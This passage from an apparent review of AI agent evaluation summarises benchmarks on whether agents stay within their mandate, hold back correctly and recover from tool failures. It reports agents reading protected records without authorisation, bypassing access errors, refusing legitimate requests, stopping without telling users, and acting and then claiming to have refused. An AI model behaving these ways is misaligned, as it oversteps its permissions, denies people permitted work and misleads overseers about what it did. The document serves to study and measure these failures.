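An agent's overall score also depends on the mix of failures in the test. Suppose only five of the 100 failures left no permitted route, and each agent behaved as before in each group. A would now respond correctly about 89 times and B about 84 times, although A would still exceed its mandate in three-quarters of the cases with no permitted route. A tester should therefore score failures with a permitted route separately from those without one.

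### Testing the same task with and without permission

A *paired test* runs the same task twice, once where an action is permitted and once where it isn't. The agent passes only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair, and one that guesses passes about a quarter of them.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests 11 model configurations on 100 pairs of office tasks, such as paying an invoice or exporting a table. The two versions in each pair differ in a record on the company's system, such as whether somebody has verified a new payee, and the agent has to find that record itself. In 42 of the tasks, the rules also restrict what the agent may read, so even looking for information can break a rule. For example, the agent might have to confirm that the payee is verified before opening the payee's bank details. A program scores each run from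 the log and the final state, without a model grader.

The best configuration, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the pairs. Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, a tie given the uncertainty, but the two failed in opposite ways. Neon never made a prohibited payment or other prohibited change, but it opened protected records too early in 34.3% of runs without authorisation. Astra seldom opened records too early, but it refused or put off 31.8% of the requests it should have carried out.

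| Pairs passed | Tasks that restrict reading (42) | Other tasks (58) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 72.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 10.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.7% | 34.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 1.6% | 19.5% |

With more tasks of the first kind, Astra would have won easily, and with fewer, Neon would have.

Zhao and Lin also examined when agents went wrong in 6,246 runs, 3,082 without authorisation and 3,164 with it. Agents broke a rule in 1,115 of the runs without authorisation:

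| What the agent did | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Opened a protected record before checking whether it could | 78.3% |
| Changed or disclosed something before it had enough information | 12.4% |
| Made the wrong decision with enough information | 9.3% |

About four in five of the early reads came at the agent's first step. In the runs with authorisation, agents failed 1,204 times, and in 66.0% of those failures they never looked at the record that would have settled the question. A test that scored only the final decision would miss most of this behaviour.

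In a separate set of 12 tasks that restricted reading, a short checklist of what to confirm raised the pass rates of all four models tested from between 30.6% and 86.1% to at least 97.2%. The checklist didn't contain the answers, but its writer had to know which rules applied.

The scores on the 100 main pairs are weak evidence of how models would do in ordinary office work, because Zhao and Lin used models' results to choose the tasks. At a late stage, they replaced five of the easier pairs with five that no model had passed. The tasks also don't depend on a tool failing, so DeputyBench tests whether agents stay within their mandate but not how they recover from faults.

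Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included tool failure among eight reasons for an agent to hold back in *AgentAbstain*. They tested 17 models on 263 pairs, each with one version where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. The best model passed 59.5% of the pairs. On the pairs with a failed tool, pass rates ranged from 25.1% to 76.1%. Across all the pairs, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the versions where they should act, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the versions where they should hold back.

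Agents that should have held back sometimes took no harmful action but never told the user they were stopping (17.8% of runs). The user then doesn't know the task needs attention, so these runs don't count as honest failures. In another 115 runs (2.6%), the agent acted and then claimed to have refused. A grader that read only the final answer would have passed all 115, but checking the action log caught 98.

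### How Bench2Robust separates retrying, switching and stopping

Before each run, *Bench2Robust* sets which tools can work, so it is known in advance whether the agent should retry, switch tools or hand the task over. It also adds random failures, but these clear too quickly to make a solvable task impossible on their own.

Seven models did worse with these failures in 69 of 70 comparisons, by up to 46.7 percentage points. But the researchers used the tasks that had no remaining route to success only for training, because the benchmarks they built on give no credit for stopping. The final test therefore doesn't penalize an agent for never giving up.

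The treatment of access errors is a more serious problem for testing restraint. Some of the random failures show the agent the message `HTTP 401/403 Forbidden`. According to the recovery notes, the agent should retry at least once and hand the task over only after it has exhausted retries and other tools. One of those tools identifies a customer by order number when the usual lookup by name or email fails. An agent that reported the 403 error immediately and stopped would fail the task.

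This is reasonable in the simulation, because no rule caused the error. But after a real refusal, the same notes could lead the agent to bypass a rule. For example, if a shop blocks access to an account after a failed identity check, the agent shouldn't use an order number to get in, since anyone holding the parcel might know it.

The notes raised the pass rate on runs with access errors from 13.5% to 25.9%, and training raised it further, but these scores don't show whether the agent had come to treat every 403 error as temporary. A paired version of the test could check this by returning the same error in two cases, one where a login had expired and one where an administrator had withdrawn access. The agent would have a record it could check to tell which had happened.

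The test also can't reveal dangerous retries, because a call that returns an error message never takes effect in the simulation. An agent therefore can't duplicate an order by repeating the call.

### Scoring considerate conduct

An agent can handle a failure within the rules and still leave a lot of work for others. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) examined this in 12 simulated healthcare tasks, such as registering an emergency patient or monitoring someone overnight in a sleep clinic. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted every task five times, for a total of 120 runs. The difficulties built up over three stages, each adding a technical fault, a problem with the patient and a staffing or workflow problem to whatever was still unresolved.

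| Plans, out of 120 | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved human support | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| Left the main task for a person to complete or decide | 0 | 54 | 88 |
| Stated one of the agent's own limits | 8 | 19 | 34 |

At the heavy stage, every plan called for human help, but only 62 made a concrete request to an identifiable person or team. With the others, staff might have had to work out who should do what. Checking for such requests is a useful addition to a recovery test, because an honest report of failure helps less if nobody knows who should act on it.

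In 49 of the heavy-stage plans, the agent went beyond its assigned role. In one run, a registration agent told a bleeding patient to keep pressure on the bandage. Bai and colleagues recorded whether such behaviour appeared, not whether it was appropriate, so the count doesn't show how many plans exceeded the agent's mandate. The advice about the bandage may have been right, and so may the agents' growing reliance on people as conditions got worse. The agents also wrote plans but didn't carry them out.

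### Does recoverability follow a law?

*Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) proposes a formula that uses an agent's success rate and cost to predict how well it recovers. The paper defines *expected recovery regret* (ERR) as the extra loss an agent incurs compared with the best possible recovery. A step adds 1 to the loss if it ends in an unresolved failure. Every step also adds a smaller amount for the tokens it uses, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before.

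To predict ERR, they first calculate an *efficiency score* (ES) from the success rate *R* and the cost *C*, measured as a share of the highest cost observed:

- ES = *R* / (1 + 0.5*C*)
- ERR ≈ 10 × (1 − ES)

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time with a cost of 0.2 has an efficiency score of 0.8 / 1.1 = 0.73, which gives a predicted ERR of about 2.7. The table compares predictions with observations for an agent with no recovery method and for four recovery methods, including the researchers' own, FORTIFY.

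| Method | ES | Predicted ERR | Observed ERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 |
| ToolBench | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 |
| ToolReflect | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 |
| CRITIC | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| FORTIFY | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

The close match is weaker evidence for a law than it looks. The derivation assumes that the loss is proportional to 1 − ES, which is most of what it is supposed to prove. The efficiency score and the observed loss also come from the same runs, and both depend on failures and token use, so they were likely to be correlated.

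The observed figures also don't seem to fit the paper's own definition of ERR. Since nobody knows the best possible recovery method, ERR is measured against the tested method with the lowest loss for that model and benchmark. That method's ERR must be zero, yet the lowest figure in the table is 1.87. An average could be above zero if different methods had the lowest loss in different settings, but the paper doesn't report this. If FORTIFY had the lowest loss in every setting, its ERR should be zero and the others should be lower by 1.87. CRITIC's observed ERR would then be 1.58, less than half the prediction. ERR would still fall in a nearly straight line as efficiency rose, but the formula would no longer predict its size.

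Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that comparing every method with the same reference may explain part of the match. They tested only open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the formula fails when costs vary widely between runs. For now, the formula is better described as a summary of success and cost than as a law.

The loss also has no term for unauthorised or harmful actions. If the two invented agents both had a cost of 0.2, the formula would predict an ERR of 2.2 for A and 5.4 for B. The formula counts A's use of a stolen password as a success and B's honest report as a failure.

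### Why a good score can mislead

Artificial failures are often simpler or more frequent than real ones, and agents may be more careful when they know they are in a test, as many were in the study by Qi and colleagues. Continuation audits reduce both problems by starting from real work sessions, although the failure is still invented.

Model graders make mistakes too, and an early one in RetryRealistic was little better than chance. Fixed rules are more consistent, but they catch only what somebody thought to look for. According to Zhao and Lin, fixed rules caught 69.8% of the harmful runs in SABER, a test of coding agents, and a model grader caught the rest. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) includes tasks that an agent can't fully complete without breaking a rule, and some of the violations were serious and took forms its designers hadn't expected. A tester should therefore use rules for known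 violations and have people read a sample of the logs.

Scores also vary by chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores still varied when the models were set to make the least random choices. They calculated that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement, as summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

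An average score also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. One agent in that study solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts. Consistency is especially important for restraint, because an agent that respects a refusal four times out of five is still unsafe to run unsupervised.

Small samples can miss rare but severe events altogether. Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without destroying anything. If it actually did so in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no case in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore shows only that the true rate is probably no higher than about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs:

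| Test runs without an event | Highest plausible rate | Events in 10,000 real failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These limits assume that the test runs are independent and that the failures tested resemble those the agent will meet in use. Running ten tasks 30 times each also gives 300 runs, but it provides little information about how the agent would handle a new task.

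Testers can observe more harmful actions by using only situations where a harmful route is open. An agent that took that route in 10% of such runs would do so about 30 times in a test of 300. Its rate of harmful actions in everyday use would be much lower. If one in 200 real failures left such a route open, and the agent behaved as it had in the test, it would take a harmful action after about one failure in 2,000.
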